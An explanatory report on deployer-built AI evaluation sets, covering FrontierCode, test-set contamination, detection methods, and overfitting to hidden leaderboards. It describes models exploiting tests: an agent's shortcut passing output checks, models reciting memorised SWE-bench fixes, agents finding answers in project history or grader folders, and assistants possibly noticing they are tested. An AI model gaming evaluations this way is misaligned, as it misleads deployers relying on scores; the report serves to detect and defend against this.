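- One runs the agent's new tests on the old, faulty code. The tests must fail there, or they do not detect the fault.
- Another limits which files and how many lines the agent may change.
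- For open-ended tasks, a language model adapts the project's tests to the names and wording the agent happened to choose, so that a valid solution does not fail over a label.

Lu and colleagues published one task in detail. The agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but a later change to where the function sends its text would separate the first line from the rest. The maintainer had made this a blocker.

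To keep the tasks out of training data, Cognition doesn't plan to release them, but it lets any developer have a model evaluated on them. Developers can still learn from the published descriptions what kind of behaviour the maintainers want. For example, a researcher who has read about the warning function can write training tasks that penalise the same shortcut without seeing any more of the evaluation tasks.

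Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on 27 October 2026, is more explicitly based on a deployer's complaints about models. Cognition says that, in its experience with Devin, models struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and foresee the consequences of their changes. The new version draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. Many of its criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a prompt reports a fault in one part of the code and a sibling part has the same fault, the agent should fix both. Cognition also corrected its sources, so in 80% of the tasks its reference solution differs from the change the project adopted.

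Anthropic cites these tests when it launches models. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic's June announcement of Claude Fable 5 mentioned FrontierCode, on which the model scored 29.3% against 13.4% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's November product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists FrontierCode 2.0 first in its benchmark table, with Fable 5.2 at 49.1%, Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%.

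Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5.1 by 16.7 points, which might suggest that Anthropic had worked on the weaknesses Cognition described. Other rows in the same table make this hard to conclude:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4% | 49.1% | 16.7 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 13.6 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 20.0 |
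| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | 52.6% | 74.6% | 22.0 |
| Remote Labor Index (knowledge work) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 23.4 |

The model improved about as much on work unrelated to Cognition's maintainers. The timing also makes it less likely that FrontierCode 2.0 influenced the model, because Anthropic's page was up by 21 November, less than four weeks after the test appeared, although Anthropic may have seen the test or heard its criticisms earlier. The test could have a stronger effect later, since a developer that puts a test at the top of its launch table has a reason to do well on it next time.

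### Conflicts of interest

Cognition buys models from Anthropic and other developers for use in Devin, and it also trains its own. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a score of 50.0% for SWE-2 on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 and at a much lower cost. Because Cognition writes the test, publishes the ranking and sells one of the competing models, it has an obvious incentive to favour its own model.

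The published scores give little sign that Cognition yielded to it. On FrontierCode 2.0, SWE-2 dropped to 23.9% and fell behind three models that it had beaten on version 1.1, and Cognition published both results side by side. SWE-2 also does not seem to have been fitted narrowly to the older tasks. It leads Kimi K3, the open-weight model Cognition built it from, by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 points on version 2.0. However, both versions come from the same company and method, so this comparison would not reveal a shared bias towards Cognition's idea of good code.

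Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, studied how such a bias could arise without bad intent at data companies such as Scale AI, which sell training data to developers and also rank the finished models. If the same experts write the training answers and grade the test, a model trained on their answers will suit their taste.

Bansal and Maini simulated two such companies, using GPT-4o in place of one company's experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the other's. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then had GPT-4o and Claude compare the two copies on 805 new requests. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers in 50.7% of comparisons, while Claude chose it in 39.1%.

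A gap of nearly 12 points is too large to be chance, but the experiment does not show whether Claude, GPT-4o or both favoured their own pupils. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures come from the same 93 verdicts, divided by different totals. The difference between the figures therefore does not reflect how the two models judge, though Bansal and Maini suggest that it may.

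Bansal and Maini recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties and that separate organisations do the training and the testing. Deployers have different ties from data vendors. Harvey and Thomson Reuters sell products built on the models they praise, and a launch announcement advertises the customer as well as the model. A deployer also has a strong reason to measure honestly, because it will have to use the model it picks. The conflict of interest mostly affects what it publishes, so a developer can probably trust a private report of weaknesses more than a quotation written for a launch.

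Cognition chooses a model by having its best engineers use it for a day of real work and asking whether they would keep the code, rather than by relying on scores. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Silas Alberti, whose team trains and tests the models behind Devin, says that "we trust no eval". Cognition has seen models do well on a benchmark and then fail when its engineers used them.

### Reasons to share or withhold

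A deployer that persuades a developer to fix a fault in a general model pays for the fix alone and shares it with everyone. Let *B* be what the fix is worth to the deployer and *p* the increase in the chance of a fix if it shares its set. Let *R* be any reward from the developer, *C* the extra cost of making the set fit to share, and *L* what the deployer loses when rivals improve or secrets leak. Sharing pays if

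*pB* + *R* > *C* + *L*.

Suppose better handling of return periods would save the retailer $50,000, and sharing its evaluation set raises the chance of a fix by 10 percentage points. The expected benefit of sharing is $5,000, so if legal review and removing confidential material cost $12,000, sharing would not be worthwhile. Four retailers with the same problem would together expect a benefit of $20,000 from a joint set. If that set also cost $12,000, it would be worthwhile for them to pool their items, perhaps through a trade association, though each would prefer that the other three paid.

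The loss *L* varies a great deal between businesses. A retailer competes on goods and prices, so it still saves money on complaints if every other shop gets the same improvement. Cognition competes on the quality of its agent, Devin, and a better general model also helps Cursor and Anthropic, whose Claude Code competes with Devin. Cognition therefore has more to lose from giving Anthropic its tasks than from giving it a score and a list of weaknesses.

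Developers' rewards can make up for some of this because, unlike the fix, they go only to the company that shares. These rewards have included GPT-4 access, free runs and researchers' time, and early access to a new model works the same way. Cognition also benefits from publishing a ranking, without any developer having to provide a reward, because the ranking attracts attention and encourages several developers at once to work on the faults that trouble Devin's users. A retailer's refund test would not attract such interest, so the retailer depends more on what the developer is willing to offer.

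### Whether any released model changed

GPT‑4.1 is the best-documented case of deployers' needs shaping a released model. OpenAI wrote an internal instruction-following eval based on real uses and feedback from API customers, who are mostly deployers. Customer feedback determined the eval's six categories, which include following a format, obeying a ban such as "Don't ask the user to contact support", and admitting when information is missing. On the eval's hard prompts, GPT‑4o scored 29.2% and GPT‑4.1 scored 49.1%.

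OpenAI's Michelle Pokrass discusses this work in a podcast. The account here comes from a machine-written summary on the site TubeGraph, so its details may be unreliable. According to the summary, OpenAI used the eval as a "north star" during development. The team spent three months on evals, three on training and a final month on tests with outside partners, whose feedback went into further rounds of training. Customers seldom asked for a specific eval. Instead, they reported that something was "kind of weird" in one use, and OpenAI's staff had to write prompts to find out what was wrong.

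This is good evidence that customers' complaints can become an eval and that the eval can guide training. But OpenAI's staff turned the complaints into the eval, and OpenAI does not credit any set that a customer supplied. Hex, a data analysis company, is close to an exception. GPT‑4.1 did almost twice as well as GPT‑4o on Hex's hardest database questions, largely because it was better at choosing the right table, a step that OpenAI says is hard to improve through prompts alone. Deployers should report this kind of weakness to developers. OpenAI does not say whether it had Hex's questions before training or only received the score afterwards.

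None of these programmes has produced a public case in which a developer names a deployer's evaluation set, explains what it changed in training because of that set, and reports the effect on a released model. There may well be unpublicised cases, since OpenAI had permission to train on the evals that customers shared and little reason to announce doing so. Deployers would usually want the details kept private too. To demonstrate the effect, a developer would need to train two versions of a model, one using the deployer's set and one without it, and let the deployer test both on items it had held back.

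## How test items leak into training, and how leakage is detected

A retailer's test items, whether shared or withheld, can get into training data without anyone meaning to cheat. The retailer may then take a high score as proof that the model is ready for its refund desk.

### Routes into training data

A developer may train on a customer's items on purpose and with permission, as OpenAI could with the evals that customers shared in return for free runs. This is harmful only if people who later rely on the score don't know about it. A developer could also train on the items secretly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that public leaderboards give developers a reason to do so. A large contract that depended on one customer's test would give them a similar reason.

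Accidental leakage seems more likely when the developer's staff write practice tasks for a skill the model lacks. A researcher who has the retailer's items open, or an AI agent with the file in its context, may write tasks that differ from the items only in the product and the price. For example, a claim for opened headphones at $64 might become a claim for opened speakers at $71. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls such a task a "semantic duplicate" of the original item, because a model that learns to solve one can solve the other, and calls training on these duplicates "soft contamination".

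Test items can also leak through stored conversations. By default, commercial API terms forbid developers to train on these, but the ban doesn't cover a customer that has opted in, or an employee who pastes a few hard items into a personal chat account to test a new model. Researchers did much the same in ChatGPT's first year. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) identified 212 relevant papers that had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of them (42%), the researchers had used the ChatGPT website, whose terms let OpenAI train on what people typed. Together, they exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks.

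Balloccu and colleagues did not count API use, because OpenAI's policy excluded API data from training. Their figures therefore cover data that OpenAI was free to train on, whether or not it did. Most of the 90 papers date from before March 2023, when OpenAI first offered ChatGPT's models through an API. But some researchers kept using the website for months afterwards, often because it was free. Several also typed in the correct answers, as examples for the model or to have it grade other answers.

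A deployer can also leak its own set by publishing it, for example by showing some items in a conference talk or posting the whole file once it thinks it has finished with it. Releasing only part of the set is safer. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a set of 100 programming tasks, with 24 public and 76 held out. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies the ways leakage happens, recommends encrypting test data and not publishing items together with their solutions.

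Test items could plausibly leak through data companies that write them for deployers and also sell training data to developers, though this route is undocumented. If the same staff write the test items and the training data, similar refund cases could end up in both without anyone copying a file.

Training data generated by language models can have the same effect. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) checked CodeAlpaca, a training set generated by GPT-3.5, and found reworded versions of 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. GPT-3.5 may have been trained on the test, or the problems may be ones that any author of programming exercises would think of.

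### Why filters miss reworded items

Developers usually try to remove known test items from the data before training. The filter for GPT-3 looked for runs of 13 words that a training document shared with a test, and the one for GPT-4 looked for matching strings of 50 characters. Such filters catch copies but not rewordings. For example, "I opened these headphones, can I still send them back?" and "Are returns OK once the headset is out of the box?" mean the same thing but have no words in common.

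Yang and colleagues measured how much a model could gain from training on test items that such a filter misses. They had a language model reword test questions until the filter no longer matched them, trained older open-weight models on the reworded questions, and then tested those models on the originals.

| Test | Model | Score before | Score after training on reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
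| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

Translation worked nearly as well. After training on Chinese versions of the MMLU questions and answer options, Llama 2 13B scored 80.9% on the English originals. The MMLU models had heavy exposure, going through the reworded test 16 times, so the results show how much contamination can raise a score but not the typical increase.

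Spiesberger and colleagues searched for naturally occurring duplicates of test problems in 260 gigabytes of training data for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish what they train on. The Olmo team had filtered this data, yet it contained duplicates of every problem in the MBPP programming test and of 76% of the problems in a set from the competition site CodeForces. Spiesberger and colleagues then tested the filters that Anthropic, OpenAI and the Olmo team have described on these duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

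Many of these duplicates were probably written by people who had never seen the test. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which is a common exercise. The retailer's set also includes common cases, such as a valid claim for opened headphones. Training data from another shop may well include the same case, and it would be wrong to count that as leakage.

A better filter finds the training examples closest in meaning to each test item, then has a language model judge whether any of them is really the same problem. Yang and colleagues proposed this method, and Spiesberger and colleagues used a version of it for their search. A developer could apply it to the retailer's items, but only if someone adds the retailer's file to the list of tests to protect.

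### What leakage does to scores

One way to measure the effect of leakage is to write a new test that is as similar as possible to an old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, which had been public since 2021. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. The researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers, then checked that they were equally hard:

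- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would have given 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which predate GSM8K or had no chance to train on it, did about equally well on both.

The worst-affected models scored about 8% lower on the new problems. With sets of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 3 or 4 points. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old test tended to have larger gaps, which suggests they had memorised part of it. But the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no gap.

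Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the strongest models' results. The developers may have filtered their training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that remembering the test added nothing. Mistral Large supports the second explanation, because it was the only Mistral model without a gap and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. Even the models with large gaps had learned some mathematics. Phi-2's score dropped by 6% on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them.

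Other researchers add test items to training data themselves, so that they know how many copies a model was trained on. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the scores, while about 100 copies brought them close to the maximum. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, so the models had only memorized the originals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a model with a billion parameters. Test items that appeared four times in its training data raised its score by about one point, and items that appeared 144 times raised it by 19.

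A single copy of the retailer's file among trillions of words would therefore probably have little effect on a model's score on it. This estimate is uncertain for current models, which are far larger, because larger models in the MATH experiment gained more from the same number of copies. Further training on new text weakened that effect.

Leakage late in training is more serious. Spiesberger and colleagues wrote four reworded versions of each of 125 items from MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. They put these 500 examples into a fine-tuning set of 10,000, so that each item had duplicates at about the rate they had estimated for MBPP items in Olmo's data. Three models fine-tuned on this set were then tested on 125 other MuSR items that had no duplicates in it. They scored 10 to 11 points higher than versions fine-tuned without the duplicates. For Olmo, more than half of this difference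 arose because the version fine-tuned without duplicates got worse during training.

The gains in the MATH experiment vanished when the problems were reworded, while those in the MuSR experiment carried over to new items. Differences between the models may explain this. The MATH models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost no problems they had not memorised. The MuSR models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and saw each item in several versions, so they could learn something about how such questions work. A set that a deployer hands over is more likely to enter training through fine-tuning than through a web crawl, so the MuSR experiment is the better guide.

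### The case of SWE-bench Verified

For about 18 months, developers used SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of programming ability. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older test and kept 500. In each task, a model receives a description of a fault in an open-source Python project and has to repair the code, and hidden tests check the repair. In the six months to early 2026, the best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures.

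OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, mostly of the kinds OpenAI later found in SWE-Bench Pro. In 35.5%, the hidden tests were too strict, and in 18.8% they checked for features the description never mentioned.

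The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks in the audit. It amounts to 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the 500 in the whole test, so a model that worked only from the descriptions would struggle to score much above 84%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research group that runs the test independently, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% faulty samples and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

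The faulty tasks also exposed the contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, a Django task, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the parameter was added around Django 4.1. This information seems to have come from Django's release notes, so the model may never have been trained on the benchmark item itself.

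OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns, looking for details they could not have worked out:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact repair for one task from a short piece of its description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a repair had changed and quoted a programmer's comment from it word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, supplied details of the problem and the repair, including line numbers.

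GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the conversations and had people review the strongest examples. The evidence of exposure is convincing for these tasks, but it does not show how many points each model gained, although OpenAI found that models did better on problems they had seen. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and asked other developers to do the same.

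OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had found some contamination there, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory. The best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, less than five months after recommending the test, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. It now calls for tests that experienced developers write specifically for evaluating models.

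No single test has taken over since. Cognition's FrontierCode and Pigott's ExpertCrowd-SWE both use tasks written by experienced programmers and keep most or all of them private. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard should be trusted without an audit trail. The trail would include the results of leakage checks, the requirements that hidden tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

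Agents can also find answers during a test, even if none leaked into training. The fix for each SWE-bench task is part of the project's later history, so Epoch AI deletes that history and cuts off network access before the agent starts. The retailer should likewise make sure the refund assistant's tools cannot open the folder that holds the graders.

### Public benchmarks and private sets

Leakage from public benchmarks may overstate the risk to a retailer's private test set. Thousands of people copy and discuss a popular benchmark, and the answers to SWE-bench are part of widely used software. The retailer's file exists in only a few places, which web crawlers cannot reach. It would have to enter training many times, or late in training, to raise the score much.

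In other ways the public results understate the risk. Every large developer knows about GSM8K and can filter it out of the training data, and outside researchers can write a matching test to check for leakage. Nobody outside will write one for the retailer's refund set. The retailer also sends its file directly to the people who train the model, along with the graders and an explanation of each rule, so any leak will include the answers.

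The reassuring result for the strongest models on GSM1k may not apply either. Those models could do school mathematics without having seen the test, so memorising it gained them little. But a model can't work out this retailer's own rules from general ability, so if the items don't include the policy text, memorising the items could raise its score a great deal.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker placed in a test's files. A developer can search its training data for the marker and remove any document that contains it. If the filter fails, the marker may show up in the finished model, which would suggest that the test leaked into training. OpenAI recommends strict filtering by canary strings, along with password protection for test files.

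Suppose the retailer's canary is a random string of 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. The retailer gives the model the first 16 characters and asks for the rest. A model that had never seen the string would have a 1 in 16¹⁶ chance, or about 1 in 18 billion billion, of guessing correctly. A correct answer would be almost conclusive evidence that the training data included text containing the string.

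A wrong answer is much weaker evidence, because models rarely memorise text they have seen only once or twice. If the developer can supply the probabilities that the model assigns to text, the retailer can run a more sensitive check. It makes up 999 other strings in the same format and checks whether the model assigns the real one a higher probability than any of them. A model that had never seen the real string would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier research that compares a planted sequence with random ones in this way.

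The retailer also has to decide where to put the string. If it appears only at the top of the file, it will be lost when someone copies out a single item. If each item carries it in a field that the model never receives, it survives copying but doesn't protect the API logs, which won't contain it. If it is in the prompt, the logs will contain it, but the assistant will receive a strange code in every test conversation and may detect that it is being tested. The separate field is probably best for a file the retailer hands over, provided that the developer agrees to filter for the string.

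### Testing whether a model knows the order of the file

Oren and colleagues devised a test that needs no marker. It requires the items to be exchangeable, meaning that they could equally well have come in any other order. If the retailer shuffles its 400 items before saving the file, a model that was never trained on the file is no more likely to assign a high probability to the saved order than to any other. A model trained on the file several times may assign the saved order a higher probability because it has learned which item follows which.

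The test works as follows:

1. Join the items in their original order and record the log-probability that the model assigns to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the items *m* times and record the log-probability of each new order.
3. Count the number *b* of shuffled orders that the model finds more probable than the original.
4. Calculate *p* = (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

This *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model has never seen the file. With 99 shuffles, none of them more probable than the original, it is 1/100, or 0.01. With *m* shuffles, it cannot fall below 1/(*m* + 1). Stronger evidence therefore requires many more shuffles, and the whole file has to be run through the model again for each one.

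Oren and colleagues therefore also give a cheaper version. They cut the file into consecutive pieces and shuffle the items only within each piece. For piece *i*, they calculate

*sᵢ* = log-probability of the original order − average log-probability of the shuffled orders.

If a model has never seen the file, the *sᵢ* should average about zero. A standard *t*-test shows whether their average is too far above zero to be due to chance. Splitting a set of 1,000 items into 10 to 20 pieces worked best, so the retailer might split its 400 items into 20 pieces of 20.

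To test the method, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items. The *t*-test did not detect any of the three sets that appeared once in the training data, with *p*-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected those that appeared ten times or more, with *p*-values below 10⁻¹⁰. Detection became reliable at about four copies. One or two copies usually have little effect on a score, so the contamination that the test misses is mostly unimportant, at least when the copies are exact.

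The retailer must shuffle the file before sending it. The invented set would naturally list 240 small valid claims, then 20 large ones, then the refusals and the questions. A model that had never seen the file might still assign that order a higher probability than a random one, and the test would then wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the file.

The other obstacle is that a deployer that can only send prompts and read replies cannot get the log-probability of a text it supplies. It would have to ask the developer to run the test and trust the result. Developers also normally split a file into separate examples and mix them with other data for fine-tuning, which destroys the order that the test depends on.

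### Watermarked items

A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers don't notice. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) watermark test questions before release by having a language model reword them. For each token the model generates, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the model becomes more likely to choose a token from that half. The reworded questions contain far more green tokens than the 50% expected by chance.

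A model that trains on these questions picks up a little of the bias. To test for it, somebody feeds the questions to the model and records which token it predicts at each position. Anyone who has the key can then count how many predictions are green. A model that has not seen the questions should predict green tokens half the time. In one experiment, a contaminated model did so for 53% of about 47,000 predictions. The probability of getting that result by chance is less than 1 in 10³⁷, although 53% of only 500 predictions would be weak evidence of contamination.

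Sander and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters and varied how many times the training data included three watermarked tests. After four exposures, scores on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, rose by 4.3 points, with a *p*-value of 0.001. Scores on the related ARC-Challenge rose by 3.1 points, but the *p*-value was only about 0.06 because that test has little more than half as many tokens. After eight exposures, scores on all three tests were about 10 points higher than without exposure, and the *p*-values were all below 0.0001.

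The retailer's set might be too short for this. If the shoppers' messages in the 400 items totalled 16,000 tokens, a quarter of the length of ARC-Challenge, four exposures with the same bias would give a *p*-value of about 0.2. Watermarking would also tidy up the shoppers' misspelt messages, because a language model has to reword them. Sander and colleagues suggest adding watermarked text around questions that are hard to reword, so the retailer could watermark the notes that explain each item and leave the shoppers' messages unchanged.

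As with the order test, the deployer needs help from whoever holds the model's weights. The developer could run the test without revealing the weights, but would need the key.

### A withheld twin set

A deployer with only API access can still check for leakage by comparing scores. The retailer draws 800 requests at random from the same month, turns them into test items in the same way, and splits them at random into two sets of 400. It shares one set with the developer and withholds the other. If the developer's next model does much better on the shared set than on the withheld set, its score on the shared set is inflated.

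Suppose the model's true pass rate is about 80% on both sets. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 × (1/400 + 1/400)) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

The retailer only wants to know whether the model scores higher on the shared set, so it can use a one-sided test. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the gap has to be at least 1.645 standard errors, or about 4.7 points. The model would therefore have to pass at least 19 more of the shared items than of the withheld ones. For example, 336 shared passes against 316 withheld passes would be significant, but 336 against 322 would not.

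The test will often miss small effects. The retailer would detect a 7-point rise in the shared score due to leakage about 80% of the time, but a 3-point rise only about 28% of the time. To detect a 3-point rise 80% of the time, it would need about 2,200 items in each set.

The retailer can make a more precise comparison by also running both sets on the old model, which predates the sharing. Comparing the gain on the shared items with the gain on the withheld ones removes most of the effect of chance in how the items were split. If about 10% of the items in each set change from pass to fail or the reverse, the standard error falls to 2.2 points, and a difference of 3.7 points between the gains would be significant.

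A developer can produce a significant gap without training on the items, by repeatedly picking the version that scores best on the shared set. The retailer therefore learns not to trust the shared score, but has no proof of a breach of contract. A canary string that the model can recite is better evidence of a breach, but it doesn't show how much the score has risen.

Withheld items can still leak through the API when a model is tested on them. Zhang and colleagues worried that this might happen to GSM1k. They believed that developers do not usually train on API data, but kept back a small number of finished problems in case that belief was wrong. The retailer could likewise keep back 100 of its items and run them only if it has reason to suspect that the rest have leaked.

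### Reworded items and reinforcement learning

All four methods work best when the developer trained on exact copies of the items. Developers more often reword the items or use them for reinforcement learning, and both practices leave much less evidence.

| Method | What the deployer needs | After training on reworded items | After reinforcement learning on the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Replies to prompts | Fails, because the string is gone | Usually fails |
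| Order test | Log-probabilities of supplied text | Fails | Fails |
| Watermark | The model's predicted tokens and the key | Weak or absent | Usually fails |
| Withheld twin set | API access and twice as many items | Works only if the gain is limited to the shared items | Works only if the gain is limited to the shared items |

Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers, and the text of the question normally serves only as context, so training does not push the model to memorise a canary string, a watermark or the order of a file. Sander and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking has the same weakness when a developer trains only on the answers to watermarked questions.

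Other detection methods look for signs of memorisation in a model's answers. Most compare the model's confidence on suspect questions with its confidence on similar, unseen ones. Wang and colleagues tested ten such methods on models trained on half the questions in several tests, along with worked answers. Some methods detected this at first, but most became less effective after the models had a short period of reinforcement learning on other questions, even though their scores stayed inflated. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker detection mainly to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one training step can change a model. In their analysis, clipping brings the model's confidence on unseen questions closer to its confidence on the ones it trained on.

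This sequence is an ordinary way to train a reasoning model, so a developer could hide contamination without trying to. The detection methods did no better when models were contaminated last, after they were already good at reasoning. Nearly all the methods performed about as well as guessing, because the models had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind.

A withheld twin set can also miss leakage. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MuSR, its score rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on that half and to 87.3% on the other. Reworded copies had almost the same effect. A deployer that had withheld the second half would have seen a gap of 0.6 points and concluded that nothing had leaked. On MBPP, however, exact copies raised the score by 16.6 points on the half used for training and by only 2.4 points on the other.

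The retailer might not mind a gain that extends to the withheld items. If those items are a fair sample of its customers' requests, the assistant has improved at the job, however the developer achieved it. But the assistant may have learned to handle features that both sets share and real conversations lack, such as the language model that plays the shopper and the small copy of the order database. On TrueDetective, another test of reasoning about stories, the fine-tuned Olmo models improved little or not at all. That result is weak evidence, because Olmo scored close to chance from the start.

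Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting results on a control test from the same field, where the model already scores well above chance. For the retailer, a good control would be a set that other staff write using a different simulated shopper, or a sample of next month's real conversations that its managers grade by hand. If the assistant improves on both original sets but not on the control, the retailer should not expect its customers to notice much difference.

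Even a search of the developer's training data for reworded copies would not rule out leakage. The language model that Spiesberger and colleagues used as a judge recognised at least 96% of the closest duplicates, but when the training example was a broader or narrower version of the test problem, it missed about 17% of the MBPP cases and 30% of the CodeForces ones.

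## Overfitting to a hidden set that is used many times

A score can be misleading even if no test item leaks into training. Suppose the retailer keeps its 400 items on its own computers, tests each candidate model through the API and sends the developer only the scores. After each score, the developer changes something and submits again. The developer keeps changes that raise the score, including some that helped only because of quirks in these 400 requests. The model becomes partly fitted to the test set, and its score tends to be higher than its pass rate on new requests. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting, and it can happen even when the developer isn't trying to game the test.

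Public competitions face the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest based on reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024, and then acknowledged a risk of overfitting.

### The best of 20 models

If the retailer picks a model before seeing any scores, a result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the score is likely to stray. With *n* items, there is at most a 5% chance that the score differs from the true pass rate by more than

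√(ln(2/0.05) / (2*n*)).

For 400 items this is √(ln 40 / 800) = 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points. The inequality holds for any true pass rate, so it is cautious. With a true rate of 80%, the standard error is 2 points and about 95% of scores fall within 4 points of the true rate. The formula assumes that every item counts equally. The retailer counts each large claim five times, so its total is about as precise as one from 262 equally weighted items.

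Now suppose the developer trains 20 checkpoints, each with a true pass rate of exactly 80%, and submits them all. Their scores will scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring checkpoint will score about 83.7%. The extra 3.7 points are luck, and the checkpoint will lose them when real shoppers use it, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

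Checkpoints from one training run usually fail many of the same requests, so the chance errors in their scores are not independent. If their scores had a correlation of 0.75, the expected inflation would fall by half, to about 1.9 points. If the checkpoints' true pass rates varied as much as the chance errors do, the winner would score about 5.3 points above the group's average, and about half of that lead would come from a higher true pass rate. The developer would then have good reason to choose the winner, although its score would still overstate its true pass rate.

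### Choices guided by earlier scores

If the developer fixes *k* models in advance, Hoeffding's inequality covers all of them at once when 2*k* replaces the 2 inside the logarithm. For 400 items, the margin is 9.1 points for 20 models and 11.5 points for 1,000. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of *k*, but it can still be large when the set is small. With 100 items and 10,000 models, it would be about 25 points.

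The calculation fails when the developer chooses each model after seeing the scores of earlier ones, because the later models are no longer independent of the items. As an extreme example, suppose each of the 400 items had only two possible answers, "pay" and "do not pay". The developer submits 200 lists of random guesses, discards those that score below 50%, and takes the majority answer among the remaining lists for each item. The remaining lists are right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages into a final list that scores about 65%. On new requests the same method would score 50%, because it uses no knowledge of refunds.

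In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) call this a boosting attack. They proved that it inflates scores in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), so four times as many submissions can double the inflation. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, tried to control overfitting mainly by limiting how often people could submit, and partly by rounding scores. Blum and Hardt showed that the attack still works if the rounding error is no larger than 1/√*n*. For the refund set, 1/√*n* is 5 points, so rounding scores to whole percentages would not protect against the attack.

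### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's alternative gives participants less to learn from. Their mechanism, the Ladder, handles each submission as follows:

1. It scores the new model on the hidden items.
2. If the score beats the best one so far by more than a fixed step, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that step.
3. Otherwise it publishes the old best score again.

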